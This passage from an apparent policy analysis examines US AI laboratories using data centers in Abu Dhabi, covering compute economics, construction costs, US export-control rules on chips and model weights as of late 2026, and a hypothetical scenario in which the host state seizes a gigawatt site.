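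Gan's economic model gives a rough estimate of the gain. Suppose a laboratory has 2 GW at home and divides it as in Gan's baseline, with 1 GW for making models more capable and 900 MW for serving customers. If it moved 200 MW of customer work to Abu Dhabi, it could raise research compute to 1.2 GW. Research would then go about 10 percent faster, because its pace grows with the square root of research compute. A gigawatt abroad could take over all the customer work, making research 38 percent faster. More capacity abroad would not free any more compute at home, because the laboratory would have no customer work left to move.

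The laboratory would also keep the revenue it would otherwise lose by dropping those customers. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100 MW data center with Blackwell chips earns nearly $200 million a month at full capacity. At that rate, 200 MW in Abu Dhabi could preserve up to about $400 million a month during a breakout.

The foreign chips can help once a breakout begins only if they are free. A site that already serves paying customers at full capacity cannot take on more, although it has already contributed by taking on customers whom the laboratory would otherwise have served from home. Some slack is likely, since Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume that chips are busy about 70 percent of the time, but much of it may disappear at busy hours.

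Research agents fall between these two uses. An agent might write code for an experiment, run it, read the results and decide what to try next. Thousands of agents can do this separately, so they don't need one enormous cluster, although their larger experiments need a block of tightly connected chips. The GB300 suits this work because Nvidia designed it for models that use a lot of computation to reason before they answer. The drawback is that the laboratory would want to use its best internal model, so the data center would have to hold weights that competitors have not seen, along with the code and results of the research. A customer service operation in Abu Dhabi needs only the weights of models already on sale.

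The host could interrupt this work in more than one way. Cutting the network would stop service to customers at once but might leave a training run going for days, since the chips and the data are in the same place.

| Use of the site | If the host cuts the power | If the host cuts only the network |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | The run stops in seconds, or when backup power ends; the laboratory loses the work since its last safe copy | The run can continue, but no further copies reach the United States |
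| Serving customers | Service stops at the same moment; training at home continues | Service stops at once; training at home continues |
| Running research agents | Research on the site stops; results already sent home survive | Agents may finish work that needs no outside contact, but the results stay on the site |

Serving customers is therefore the safest way to use a foreign site in a breakout, provided the laboratory can tolerate an interruption in revenue. The critical run stays in the United States, and the worst the host can do is force the laboratory to choose between its customers and its research, a choice it would have faced without the site.

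### Would the chips otherwise run in the United States?

All of this counts the chips in Abu Dhabi as an addition to what America has. Whether they are depends on what is scarce:

running chips = the smaller of (chips available) and (chips that the available power can run)

A new data center abroad increases the total number of chips running only if American sites lack the power to run all the available chips. The increase is at most the number of chips that would otherwise have had no power. If American sites could power every chip, the new data center only moves chips out of territory the United States governs.

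Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy argued in *Don't Offshore American AI to the Middle East* (May 2025) that selling more chips to Gulf companies would take them from American ones, because chips were scarce and every major AI company was trying to buy all it could find. They thought worries about American energy were overblown because much of the problem was regulation, which the government could change. If it didn't, companies could build in Australia, Canada, Finland or Norway.

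On the other side, *If Compute is the New Oil*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, argues that difficulty getting permits and grid connections is pushing compute abroad. Data centers used 4.4 percent of American electricity in 2023, and CSIS expects that share to triple by 2028. *AI Arrives in the Middle East*, from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, likewise presents the Gulf as a source of energy as American grids reach their limits. It forecasts more than 6 GW of data centers in the Middle East by 2030.

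The evidence has moved toward the second view since 2025, and so have Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy. In their 2026 study with Tawil, they write that the United States cannot build the world's AI infrastructure alone, partly because physical limits are too tight. Delivery of large transformers in North America now takes more than two years, and sometimes five. GE Vernova, a major maker of gas turbines, has sold out through 2028. Microsoft's chief executive has said his company's biggest problem is power rather than an excess of computing. The expansion Morales describes includes a 1.2 GW power plant to bring SpaceXAI's systems fully online, which suggests that a company can get chips faster than the electricity to run them.

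But the United States is short of grid connections rather than energy. Running 5 GW all year takes about 44 terawatt-hours, which is 1 percent of American electricity production in 2023 and more than 5 percent of the Gulf's, based on totals from Phillips-Robins and colleagues. American developers have also avoided the queue for grid connections by generating power on site, mostly with gas. At least three of the seven American Stargate sites will do so, according to Epoch AI. On-site power costs more than grid power and becomes difficult at several gigawatts, but it has kept new chips running.

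There is also no good evidence of a large stock of stored chips that Abu Dhabi could use. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that chips usually arrive at the end of construction, and they treat warehoused chips as a future risk. A company that expects a delay at home will often postpone its order, and another buyer will take its place. If that buyer is also American and has power ready, the chip shortage still determines total American computing capacity.

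The Gulf has both problems too. Informa Connect, a conference organizer, reports that new capacity there is added 100 to 200 MW at a time because grid connections and generation are limited, and it calls chip allocations the scarce resource. According to Epoch AI, reported export agreements would have let G42 or Oracle acquire 100,000 top Nvidia chips a year. At that rate, filling a gigawatt of capacity with GB300s would take three and a half to five years. The July 2026 rule change removed the need for such an allowance, at least for now, but did not increase the number of chips Nvidia can make.

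A chip in Abu Dhabi therefore probably adds less than one chip to the total that American laboratories can use. The fraction it adds is likely to be higher in 2026 than in early 2025, and it would rise further if local opposition in the United States stopped more projects. Several states have considered bills to block new data centers, and some members of Congress have proposed a national moratorium. The fraction would fall if more American data centers generated their own power or Emirati customers took up most of the new capacity in Abu Dhabi.

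### Is the UAE faster or cheaper?

Speed is the main commercial argument for building in the Gulf. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100 MW data center in the UAE took about 22 months to start operating before the war, compared with 24 months in the United States. Emirati officials can order state-owned utilities to prioritize AI projects, while an American developer has to deal with several utilities, regulators and local governments.

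Two months is a small difference for estimates this uncertain. The researchers have moderate to high confidence in their American figure and moderate to low confidence in the others. *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?*, a cost study published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, notes that nobody had built a data center of 100 MW or more in the UAE when it was written. The researchers therefore had to base the Emirati estimate on smaller sites, announced schedules and general knowledge of the country's grid.

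The American figure of 24 months also averages two kinds of project, those with their own power and those that rely on the grid. Phillips-Robins and colleagues started with 20 American sites from Epoch AI's data, where sites with their own power took an average of 13 months to open a first phase and sites on the grid took 25. They raised these to 18 and 30 months because demand for equipment and connections has grown and Epoch AI may have tracked unusually fast projects. On these estimates, an American site with its own gas turbines would open four months before the average site in the UAE.

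If the first phase of Stargate UAE opens in December 2026, it will have taken 19 months from its announcement. That would be impressive in wartime, but the best American projects have been at least as fast. The first 147 MW at Abilene started in 13 months, and New Carlisle had nearly 500 MW running within 18.

For a breakout, how soon a data center reaches full size matters more than when it opens. Epoch AI found that the large data centers it tracks take between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach a gigawatt. Its median date for Stargate UAE to reach a gigawatt is January 2028, about 2.7 years after the project was announced, which is toward the slow end of that range.

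The cost advantage is small too. *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?* finds that building and running a 100 MW site costs about the same in total in the UAE and the United States. Construction is cheaper in the UAE, but energy, surprisingly, is cheaper in the United States, which also has a more favorable climate and a larger industry. The study suggests American companies may be interested in the UAE for other reasons, including subsidies, business opportunities and protection against delays at home. Phillips-Robins and colleagues give the UAE a 3.5 percent advantage in the value of a data center over its life, mostly because they expect it to open sooner. Chips and other computing equipment make up about 80 percent of the initial cost and are similarly priced everywhere, so cheap land or labor makes little difference.

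The war could easily wipe out that advantage. Phillips-Robins and colleagues worked through two scenarios:

| Assumption or result | Short war | Prolonged war |
|---|---|---|
| Delay to construction | 6 months | 12 months |
| Rise in construction costs other than computing equipment | 10 percent | 20 percent |
| Yearly war insurance, as a share of the investment | 0.5 percent | 1 percent |
| Value compared with a site in the United States | 1.7 percent lower | 7.8 percent lower |

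The insurance figures may be too low. After the fighting began, one estimate put war insurance in the Gulf at $5 million for $100 million of coverage. If a builder had to insure a whole site at that rate every year, the premium would be five times the one in the prolonged scenario. But the delay has so far been closer to the short scenario or better. If the first phase opens in December, it will be only a few months late. Later phases may be delayed longer, because Just Security, whose article shares two authors with the Carnegie study, reported in July that the ceasefire had collapsed and that Iranian missiles had again hit Amazon data centers in Bahrain.

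A cost difference of a few percent could decide where a company builds, but a government preparing for a breakout might gladly pay it to have another gigawatt running a year earlier. That government could also build outside the Gulf. In the Carnegie model, an extra year's delay at home puts the United States behind Finland, Canada and India as well as the UAE, and in a prolonged war the UAE falls to sixth of the ten countries studied. Finland and Canada are both NATO members, and putting chips there would relieve the same shortage of power in the United States.

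## What control does Washington keep over chips abroad?

American export law still applies to an advanced chip after it leaves the United States. It can limit who owns the chip, who uses it and, since November 2026, who rents time on it. But the Commerce Department no longer decides how many chips the main companies in Abu Dhabi may buy, at least until April 2027 in G42's case. Export law also only forbids things, so it gives the American government no right to use a chip abroad or to order anyone to run a job on it.

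### How the law follows a chip

The Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces, cover American goods anywhere in the world and many foreign goods that depend on American technology. The coverage of foreign goods is essential because Nvidia designs its chips in California but has relied mostly on factories in Taiwan. A chip made in Taiwan with American software and equipment can be subject to American law, just as a chip made in Arizona is.

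The regulations cover three kinds of movement. An export takes a chip out of the United States, a reexport takes it from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer changes who uses it or what it is used for within the same foreign country. G42 could therefore need Washington's permission to sell chips to a company in Malaysia or to another company in Abu Dhabi.

When BIS requires a license, it can attach conditions, such as guards at the site, regular reports or limits on who may log in. Breaking these conditions is a violation, and under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, each willful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. Civil fines can reach twice the value of the transaction. The regulations also bind third parties. According to *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status, with AI Chip Access Limited to Approved Entities* (2026), an analysis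 by the law firm Morgan Lewis, nobody may deal with a controlled item while knowing of a violation, and "knowing" includes being aware that one is highly probable. For example, an American supplier could not lawfully service a chip that it knew someone had obtained illegally.

Prison terms deter people whom American courts can reach. A company owned by a Gulf state has more to fear from losing its supplier. BIS can put it on the Entity List, which cuts it off from American technology, and a cluster without new chips falls behind within a few years. But the listing doesn't stop chips already installed from working in the meantime.

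### The Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, in its last week in office, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, the rule's stated purpose was to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while giving the best models and large clusters of chips to countries and companies that accepted security measures.

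The rule sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies, including Norway, could buy chips with few limits. China and other countries under American arms embargoes remained shut out. The UAE and Saudi Arabia were in the large middle group, where the rule capped most sales at the equivalent of about 50,000 advanced chips per country through 2027. A company based in one of these countries could apply for a special status that raised its limit to about 320,000 over two years.

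American cloud companies could apply for a broader status that let them build abroad without individual licenses. A company with this status had to keep at least half of its total AI compute in the United States. It could put no more than a quarter outside the United States and the eighteen allies, and no more than 7 percent in any single country outside that group.

With electric power as a rough measure of compute, the 7 percent limit works out as follows:

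total compute needed = capacity in the UAE / 0.07

A company would need about 2.9 GW of capacity worldwide before it could put Stargate UAE's 200 MW first phase in Abu Dhabi, and about 14 GW for the full gigawatt. OpenAI's seven American Stargate sites, with a little over 9 GW planned, would not be enough for the full gigawatt.

If G42 owns the chips, as Epoch AI thinks it probably does, they would have counted against G42's limit instead. The first phase, equivalent to 253,000 H100s, would have fit under the limit of 320,000, but the full cluster, equivalent to about 2 million, would have been more than six times the limit. Either way, the Diffusion Rule would have allowed an American presence in the Gulf but kept it small compared with capacity in the United States, which is roughly what a government worried about a breakout on foreign soil would have wanted.

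Microsoft and Nvidia lobbied against the rule. They argued that it would make it harder for American companies to supply allies and so push those allies toward China, according to Combs (2026), in *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work in field of AI security*. The Trump administration agreed. On May 13, 2025, two days before most of the rule's requirements were due to apply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule, which it called a burden on innovation and an insult to countries in the middle group. BIS never enforced the rule, but formally rescinding it took another eighteen months.

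### The approvals of November 2025

Even after the announcement, older rules still required a license for every chip sale to the UAE and Saudi Arabia. Just Security reports that approvals moved slowly and that the first large ones, for 35,000 Blackwell chips, came only in November 2025.

Humain and G42 each received approval to buy 35,000 chips, although news accounts often leave it unclear whether the two countries had to share that number. Semafor's *Video AI startup shifts compute to Saudi as AI chips arrive* describes a separate approval for Humain's 35,000. Just Security's estimate that the chips would fill a 100 MW data center "in each country" also makes sense only if each company got the full amount.

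G42 and Humain had both wanted far more chips than Washington approved. G42 had asked for 100,000 a year. Humain told Semafor that it expected to need 400,000 over four years, and the approval covered less than a tenth of that. The Commerce Department reportedly withheld approval until the UAE had acted on its promises to invest in the United States. It then attached what it called rigorous security and reporting requirements. The full conditions are not public, but Just Security's account indicates that they included limits on Chinese companies' remote use of the chips.

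In February 2026, G42 also announced a plan of its own to track its American chips cryptographically and verify who used them. Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, told a House committee that the plan could give American policymakers "total transparency" into G42's clusters in the UAE. Combs reports that Helberg also called the plan voluntary. G42 could drop a voluntary plan without breaking any law, whereas a condition on a license is enforceable.

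### What did the July 2026 rule change?

On July 10, 2026, BIS replaced this case-by-case approach for Abu Dhabi's most important companies. The new rule, published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates Under the Export Administration Regulations*, is more complicated than most descriptions suggest.

BIS sorts countries into groups that determine how freely American companies may export to them. The rule removed the UAE from two groups for countries of concern, D:3 for chemical and biological weapons and D:4 for missile technology, and added it to A:5, the group of Washington's closest partners in export control. The change also made it easier to sell the UAE goods other than AI chips, including commercial satellites and spacecraft, according to *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment to the UAE* (Freifeld, 2026).

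On its own, moving the UAE out of country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 would have ended chip licensing for the whole country, because since May 2025 BIS had enforced its license requirement for the most advanced chips mainly in those groups. So BIS kept the requirement for the UAE by name, then created a list of approved end users who may receive advanced chips without an individual license.

The list has three parts. The first covers agencies of the UAE government, including its armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors. The second names two Emirati companies, G42 and its cloud company Core42. The third covers eight American companies (Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI) and their subsidiaries. Anthropic is not on the list, although it could probably still rent computing time from Amazon or Google.

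The exemption applies only if the company receiving the chips and every end user are on the list. G42 can buy chips for its own data centers, but it can't use its status to import them for another Emirati company. A purchaser that only pays for the chips doesn't need to be listed. BIS must decide on each application to join the list within 30 days, so the list could grow quickly.

BIS wrote that it "intends to favorably review" license applications involving MGX, the Abu Dhabi AI fund. Morgan Lewis points out that this statement is in the rule's explanatory preamble and does not authorize anything by itself, so MGX still needs a license for each transaction.

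### Near-unfettered access?

Just Security describes the result as "near-unfettered access" for the Emirati government and G42, which can now buy millions of chips without the security conditions placed on earlier shipments. But Morgan Lewis stresses that the rule "does not generally ease exports" of advanced chips to the UAE.

Both descriptions fit the text because they are about different buyers. An Emirati company outside the list still needs a license. For listed companies, the rule sets no limit on the number of chips and attaches no security or reporting requirements to their listing. The list includes G42, OpenAI and Oracle, which plan to build and run Stargate UAE, so the critics' description is more accurate for the capacity that could matter in a breakout.

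The rule still leaves BIS's controls on dangerous end uses and end users in place, even for listed companies, so G42 could not lawfully pass chips to a Chinese military laboratory. G42 and Core42 also have their status for only 270 days.

The preamble gives the two companies until April 6, 2027 to become US companies, a term the rule never defines, or apply to keep their status. Export control experts told EnterpriseAM that they had never seen such a clause and didn't know whether to take it seriously. They said one option short of selling a majority of G42 was to put its most sensitive parts under American control with a separate board. G42 told EnterpriseAM that it already had substantial ties to the United States and would comply with all requirements, but gave no plan.

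The part of the rule that takes legal effect is stricter and doesn't mention becoming a US company. The authorization for G42 and Core42 expires automatically on April 6 unless BIS gives notice otherwise. Even if G42 changed its ownership in time, it would be wise to get that notice in writing.

The deadline gives Washington some leverage, but less than it seems to. Expiry would stop license-free deliveries to G42 but wouldn't recall chips already delivered. G42 has only the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE to fill before then. The other 800 MW probably won't be ready until around January 2028, so most of the cluster's chips would normally arrive after the deadline. But OpenAI and Oracle could import those chips themselves, because their approvals have no expiry date. If they did, Washington would lose most of its leverage over G42, although an American company would own the chips.

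### What has changed since July?

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closed part of the gap that the July rule had left. Since November 19, 2026, this interim rule has required a license for chips going to any data center worldwide that provides a significant amount of computing to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. It also formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule.

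BIS measures a chip by its total processing performance, which is roughly its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The new requirement starts above a combined 12 million. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives this as about 750 H100 chips, which is 0.3 percent of the first phase of Stargate UAE. A GB300 scores at least 40,000:

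2,500 trillion operations per second × 16 bits = 40,000

The threshold is therefore 300 GB300s at most, or about four racks.

This control covers chips already abroad. If a data center starts serving a Chinese company above the threshold years after buying its chips, BIS treats the change of use as an in-country transfer, and the owner or operator needs a license. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that sellers must now warn their buyers of this. Sellers must also find out how a data center checks its customers. If it can't or won't provide enough information, BIS will presume the seller knows about the forbidden use, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

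Just Security objected in July that loosening the rules would remove the limits on Chinese companies' remote use of Emirati data centers. The November rule largely addresses that objection. It applies to G42 even while G42 is an approved end user, and it makes no exception for data centers run by American companies, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out. The rule has already had some effect. Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms* reports that Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, canceled a $150 million lease of Nvidia chips that were to be installed in Indonesia.

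But its legal basis is uncertain. BIS used to advise that providing computing power over a network was not an export, because the customer receives no chip, software or technology. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, and Congress has not passed that bill. If a court ruled that BIS had exceeded its authority, Washington would keep the older controls on shipping chips but lose much of its control over who rents time on those chips.

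BIS also published the rule with an unusual statement that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed it. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue the rule. If BIS didn't want the rule, it may not enforce it eagerly.

Saudi Arabia got none of the UAE's benefits in July. Humain still needs a license for each purchase and is not on a list of approved end users. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) explains that the November rule restored the earlier license requirements for countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which cover Saudi Arabia. The rule added a similar requirement for Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil but exempted American companies there if the suppliers file reports, an exemption it did not extend to Saudi Arabia. Even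 the 50 MW that Humain plans to dedicate to an American customer therefore depends on licenses.

The table shows who needs an individual license to receive advanced chips as of early December 2026.

| Recipient | Individual license needed? |
|---|---|
| UAE government agencies | No |
| G42 and Core42 | No, until April 6, 2027 |
| The eight American companies and their subsidiaries, in the UAE | No |
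| MGX, for chips going to the UAE | Yes, with a promise of favorable review |
| Other Emirati companies, such as du | Yes |
| Humain and other recipients in Saudi Arabia | Yes |
| Most companies in Norway | No |
| Any data center serving Chinese companies above the threshold | Yes, even if it is otherwise exempt |

The strictness of a license requirement also depends on the officials who apply it. Korea JoongAng Daily reports that between December 2025 and May 2026 the Commerce Department approved the sale of nearly 879,000 advanced chips to Chinese companies, 25 times the number it had approved for G42. These were older models than the Gulf's Blackwells, and nobody outside the government seems to know how many the companies received. Still, an administration that licenses chips for Alibaba and Tencent on that scale could presumably license almost any number for Humain, so Saudi Arabia's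 position depends more on Washington's goodwill than on the text of any rule.

### What did each side get?

The government justifies the July rule by pointing to the UAE's record as a partner. The rule cites the UAE's part in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran, and more than $1 trillion in Emirati investment in the United States. It also cites the UAE's own export controls and the American export control officer stationed there.

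The war seems to have mainly affected the timing. Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report, describes dozens of Emirati airstrikes on Iran and the interception of hundreds of missiles. Emirati officials had sought easier access to chips since the Biden administration. After the war began, they took the request directly to the White House. They pointed out that India had won better trade terms after becoming a Major Defense Partner of the United States, a status the UAE has held since 2024. An American official told the Journal that the UAE had shown itself to be a reliable ally by fighting alongside the United States.

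Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, replied that being a great partner against Iran "doesn't necessarily mean they've demonstrated the capability to keep a data center secure." He is right. Shooting down missiles is good evidence of the UAE's loyalty in this war and protects data centers from attack, but it has little to do with whether an engineer could copy a model's weights.

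The US government can point to real concessions on China. According to Phenomenal World's *Nvidia in the Gulf* (2026), talks with the Biden administration persuaded G42 to give up its investments in Chinese technology companies and remove Huawei chips from its data centers. But the break was only partial, because G42's stake in ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, went to Lunate, another firm linked to Sheikh Tahnoon, and the UAE kept working with China on 5G, drones and military technology. Helberg told Congress that the UAE had worked to address American concerns about China whenever Washington raised them, and that similar concerns arise with most American partners, even Canada.

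These concessions came well before July 2026, which supports the critics' complaint that the UAE gave up little for the new rule. Just Security finds no new security commitments and no visible concessions on China or Russia in return. The main promise was that G42 would become a US company with mostly American owners. If G42 keeps that promise, Washington would gain authority over the company that it never had through licenses. If G42 doesn't, Washington will have given up its conditions on new shipments for nine months and received little in return beyond help in a war the UAE was already fighting.

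The investment is harder to value. The UAE pledged $1.4 trillion over ten years, more than twice its annual GDP. A pledge that large may include money that Emirati funds would have invested anyway. Some of it is going into American data centers, which would add to the latent capacity that Washington governs directly.

The most serious accusation concerns the president's family. Four days before Trump's second inauguration, Sheikh Tahnoon, who controls G42, and others agreed to pay $500 million for 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company the Trump family had recently started. The president's financial disclosure for 2025 lists $263 million in income from the sale, the Journal reports. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), a reprint of a CNBC report, adds that MGX used World Liberty's digital dollar, USD1, for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency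 exchange Binance. Senator Elizabeth Warren called on Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about the July rule. At a House hearing, Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove said it "smells like it could be an illegal pay-to-play scheme."

The White House has denied any conflict of interest. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, said at the hearing that he had not discussed chips for the UAE with Trump's family or World Liberty's executives, and he called the July rule one of the administration's most significant achievements.

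The payments are documented, but there is no public proof that they influenced the rule. The timing doesn't settle the question either. Ten months passed between the World Liberty deal and the first large approval, and by July 2026 only a first batch of chips had reached G42. That delay could be evidence against a bribe, or it may only show resistance from officials who had concerns about the UAE and were holding up exports at the time. The war gave the administration a reason to overrule them whether or not the money mattered. Just Security warns that the decision may not survive a change of leadership in Washington. That is a serious risk for a company planning to fill a gigawatt of data center capacity in Abu Dhabi by 2028, since Trump's term ends in January 2029 and the chips will need replacing not long after.

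### Do export controls cover the models?

A chip in Abu Dhabi is of little use for a breakout without a strong model, so restrictions on model weights could give Washington a second form of control over the site. The Diffusion Rule required a license to export the unpublished weights of the most powerful models, meaning those trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered some models trained abroad on controlled American chips. The first phase of Stargate UAE, once full, could pass 10^26 operations in about 13 to 19 days, so a frontier model trained there would easily have exceeded the rule's threshold.

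The November 2026 rule removed both parts, according to Holland & Knight. Companies no longer need a license simply because a model is powerful, and American law no longer covers foreign-trained models just because they were trained on American chips.

The remaining control depends on where a model came from and who would receive it. American technology generally stays subject to the export regulations after it leaves the country, unless its owner has made it public. If OpenAI trained a model in Texas and sent a copy to Abu Dhabi, BIS could still forbid anyone there to pass the weights to a Chinese weapons program. BIS can also write to a company and require a license for a particular export that poses such a risk. But the older controls on end uses were written for particular dangers, such as missiles and military intelligence, and are poorly suited to a copy that goes to an Emirati company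 with ordinary commercial plans.

A model trained from scratch in Abu Dhabi is a harder case. If the training code and the engineers were American, BIS could argue that the model is still American technology. The removed provision would have settled that question for the models it covered. Without it, Washington might have to win the argument in court while the weights were already stored abroad.

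Serving customers raises fewer problems because they receive only the model's answers, not its weights. The July rule had already cleared the chips for this use, and now that the control on weights is gone, OpenAI can generally send both its commercial models and its best unreleased model to its own operation in Abu Dhabi without a license. Export law would now do little to stop an American laboratory from moving a breakout to the Gulf, and the laboratory would decide how well to guard the weights.

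## Could the host state seize a data center, and what would it gain?

A Gulf government could take physical control of a large AI data center within hours, and the chips would probably keep working for years. It would be much harder to obtain the American models that ran on them or to replace the chips once they became outdated. There is no publicly documented case of a host state seizing an AI data center. That is only mildly reassuring, because very few large American clusters ran abroad before 2026 and a host has quieter ways to get what it wants.

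### What could the host do?

The most drastic act is open nationalization, in which the state transfers ownership to itself by law or decree. In Abu Dhabi there may be little to nationalize, because G42 is paying for Stargate UAE, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and G42 will build massive AI data center in Abu Dhabi*, and probably owns the chips. A seizure there would mean breaking the contract with OpenAI and Oracle and putting another operator in charge. In 2025, Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf* suggested that Washington might fear a similar outcome, a "single national project" that pooled all the chips on the campus, especially if G42 owned the whole cluster and American companies had only the exclusive right to rent their parts of it.

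The UAE would gain less from such a seizure than the size of the site suggests. It would gain the use of chips that an Emirati company had already bought, but lose the rent. At the rate Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate for Blackwell chips, a gigawatt could earn almost $2 billion a month, although the American operators would keep part of that. But seizing any chips that OpenAI or Oracle had imported themselves, as the July 2026 rule allows, would clearly be expropriation of American property.

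In an emergency requisition, a government takes temporary use of a site without taking ownership. Many governments have this power in wartime, and a country within range of Iranian missiles could easily declare an emergency. The UAE might leave the American operators in place and order them to run Emirati government computing jobs first. American export law would not necessarily prohibit this, because the UAE's government agencies are now approved end users of advanced chips.

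The host state could also deny a data center power or access without seizing it. Most obviously, it could cut the electricity, but officials could also delay engineers' visas or the customs clearance of spare parts and blame a backlog. *AI Data Center Buildout*, a note by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that seeks clients among investors in these projects, lists water rights, grid connections and building permits among the things a government can delay or withdraw. In the Gulf, a blackout would often hurt the state too. AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the region, reports that the Saudi wealth fund pays for Humain's data centers while the energy ministry builds the generating capacity to supply them. Cutting off Humain's power would therefore leave both investments idle.

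Finally, the host can quietly threaten any of these acts to win concessions. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that hosts may gain "structural leverage" over American decisions, which they could use in a diplomatic dispute or a crisis. Quinn Emanuel explains that governments normally compete for a project before construction, but the investor can't move the campus afterward, so the host can then demand more.

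Stargate UAE only partly fits this pattern, because much of the money sunk into the site is Emirati. OpenAI can move its work elsewhere if it has free chips, which ordinarily gives it a decent response to a threat. In a breakout, it would already be using every chip it had, so the same threat would be far more serious.

Threats are also hard for outsiders to detect. If Emirati officials asked for early access to a new model in return for uninterrupted power, the deal might look like any other commercial partnership. The lack of documented seizures is therefore not evidence that hosts have never used their position as leverage.

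The law would mainly help an American company get compensation. Investment treaties often let a foreign investor bring a claim against the host state before an international tribunal. Quinn Emanuel notes that many of these treaties protect contracts as well as buildings, but that tribunals usually award money rather than order the state to return the asset. Compensation several years later would not help a laboratory that needed the chips that month. As of 2025, the United States had no bilateral investment treaty in force with the UAE or Saudi Arabia, so an American company might have to claim through a subsidiary in a third country.

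### A hypothetical seizure of one gigawatt

Suppose that in 2028 the full gigawatt of Stargate UAE is running, with 350,000 to 500,000 GB300 chips in roughly 4,900 to 6,900 racks. OpenAI uses most of the site to serve customers and the rest for research agents. A crisis breaks out, and the Emirati government decides to seize the site.

On the first day, police occupy the gates and control rooms and cut the cables to the outside world. The host needs to cut them early because OpenAI's staff in the United States could cancel logins and start deleting the weights if they had any warning. It also wants to keep the power on, because a running model's weights are in the chips' memory, which is erased when the power goes off. The United States immediately loses a gigawatt of computing capacity, even if the host never manages to use it, and OpenAI's customers lose service unless other sites have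 room for them.

By the end of the first month, a competent new operator could probably have much of the site working again. It would have to replace the software that assigns jobs, manages the network and detects faults, some of which belongs to the Americans. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI, with Nvidia's help, began training on its Colossus cluster 19 days after the first rack arrived. The Emiratis would start with racks that were already wired, but without help from Nvidia's engineers.

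Staffing could be the bigger problem. Just Security cites an estimate that about 15 percent of the UAE's AI workers were educated in the country, compared with more than 50 percent in Saudi Arabia and over 90 percent in Israel. Foreign engineers could leave during a confrontation with Washington, and any Americans who stayed would risk breaking US law. Some expertise would remain, because G42 and its cloud company have experience with large clusters, but the site would be short of people who know how to get the most out of it.

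The host would also need a model. If it could not get OpenAI's weights, it could download a model with published weights, such as Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte per weight, it takes up 2.8 terabytes, so a single GB300 rack could run it easily, and the seized site could run thousands of copies. G42 is already interested in such models. Its chief executive called frontier open models "essential" when the company joined an alliance started by Nvidia (Combs, 2026, *UAE's G42 joins Open Secure AI Alliance started by Nvidia*).

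But K3 was weaker than the best American models, at least at hacking. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes tests by the British and American governments' AI institutes in which K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company's network, while the leading American models averaged 28.5. K3 finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, and the strongest American models did so six or seven times. Both kinds of model will have improved by 2028, but nobody knows whether the gap will be wider or narrower.

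Over the first year, the host could use the site to train its own model. On paper, a gigawatt of capacity could match the largest training run of 2025 in less than three weeks. The UAE has trained models before, but on a much smaller scale. Its state-funded Technology Innovation Institute trained Falcon 180B in 2023 on about 4,096 chips rented from Amazon. Running a hundred times as many chips together is a different engineering problem, and the host would still need good data and researchers who know how to use it.

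The hardware would decline slowly. When Meta trained a model on 16,384 H100s in 2024, it counted 220 faults in the chips or their memory over 54 days, a rate of about nine faults a year per hundred chips. Not every fault destroys a chip, and technicians could strip broken racks for parts. Pumps, power supplies and network equipment would fail too, but losing about a tenth of capacity in the first year seems more plausible than a collapse. Without software updates, security holes would go unpatched, though much of the software for running AI models is public and would remain available.

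Replacing the chips would be harder than keeping them running. Just Security cites estimates that China's main chipmaker would produce about 400,000 of Huawei's AI chips in 2025, probably too few even for China's own needs. In *From Crude to Compute*, Soliman (2025) likewise finds that China cannot yet supply advanced chips for gigawatt sites abroad, but thinks it may close the gap in a few years. By 2028, a host that had lost access to Nvidia might therefore be able to buy Chinese chips instead. If it couldn't, its share of the world's compute would shrink quickly even if all its existing chips kept working.

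### Could the operator lock the host out?

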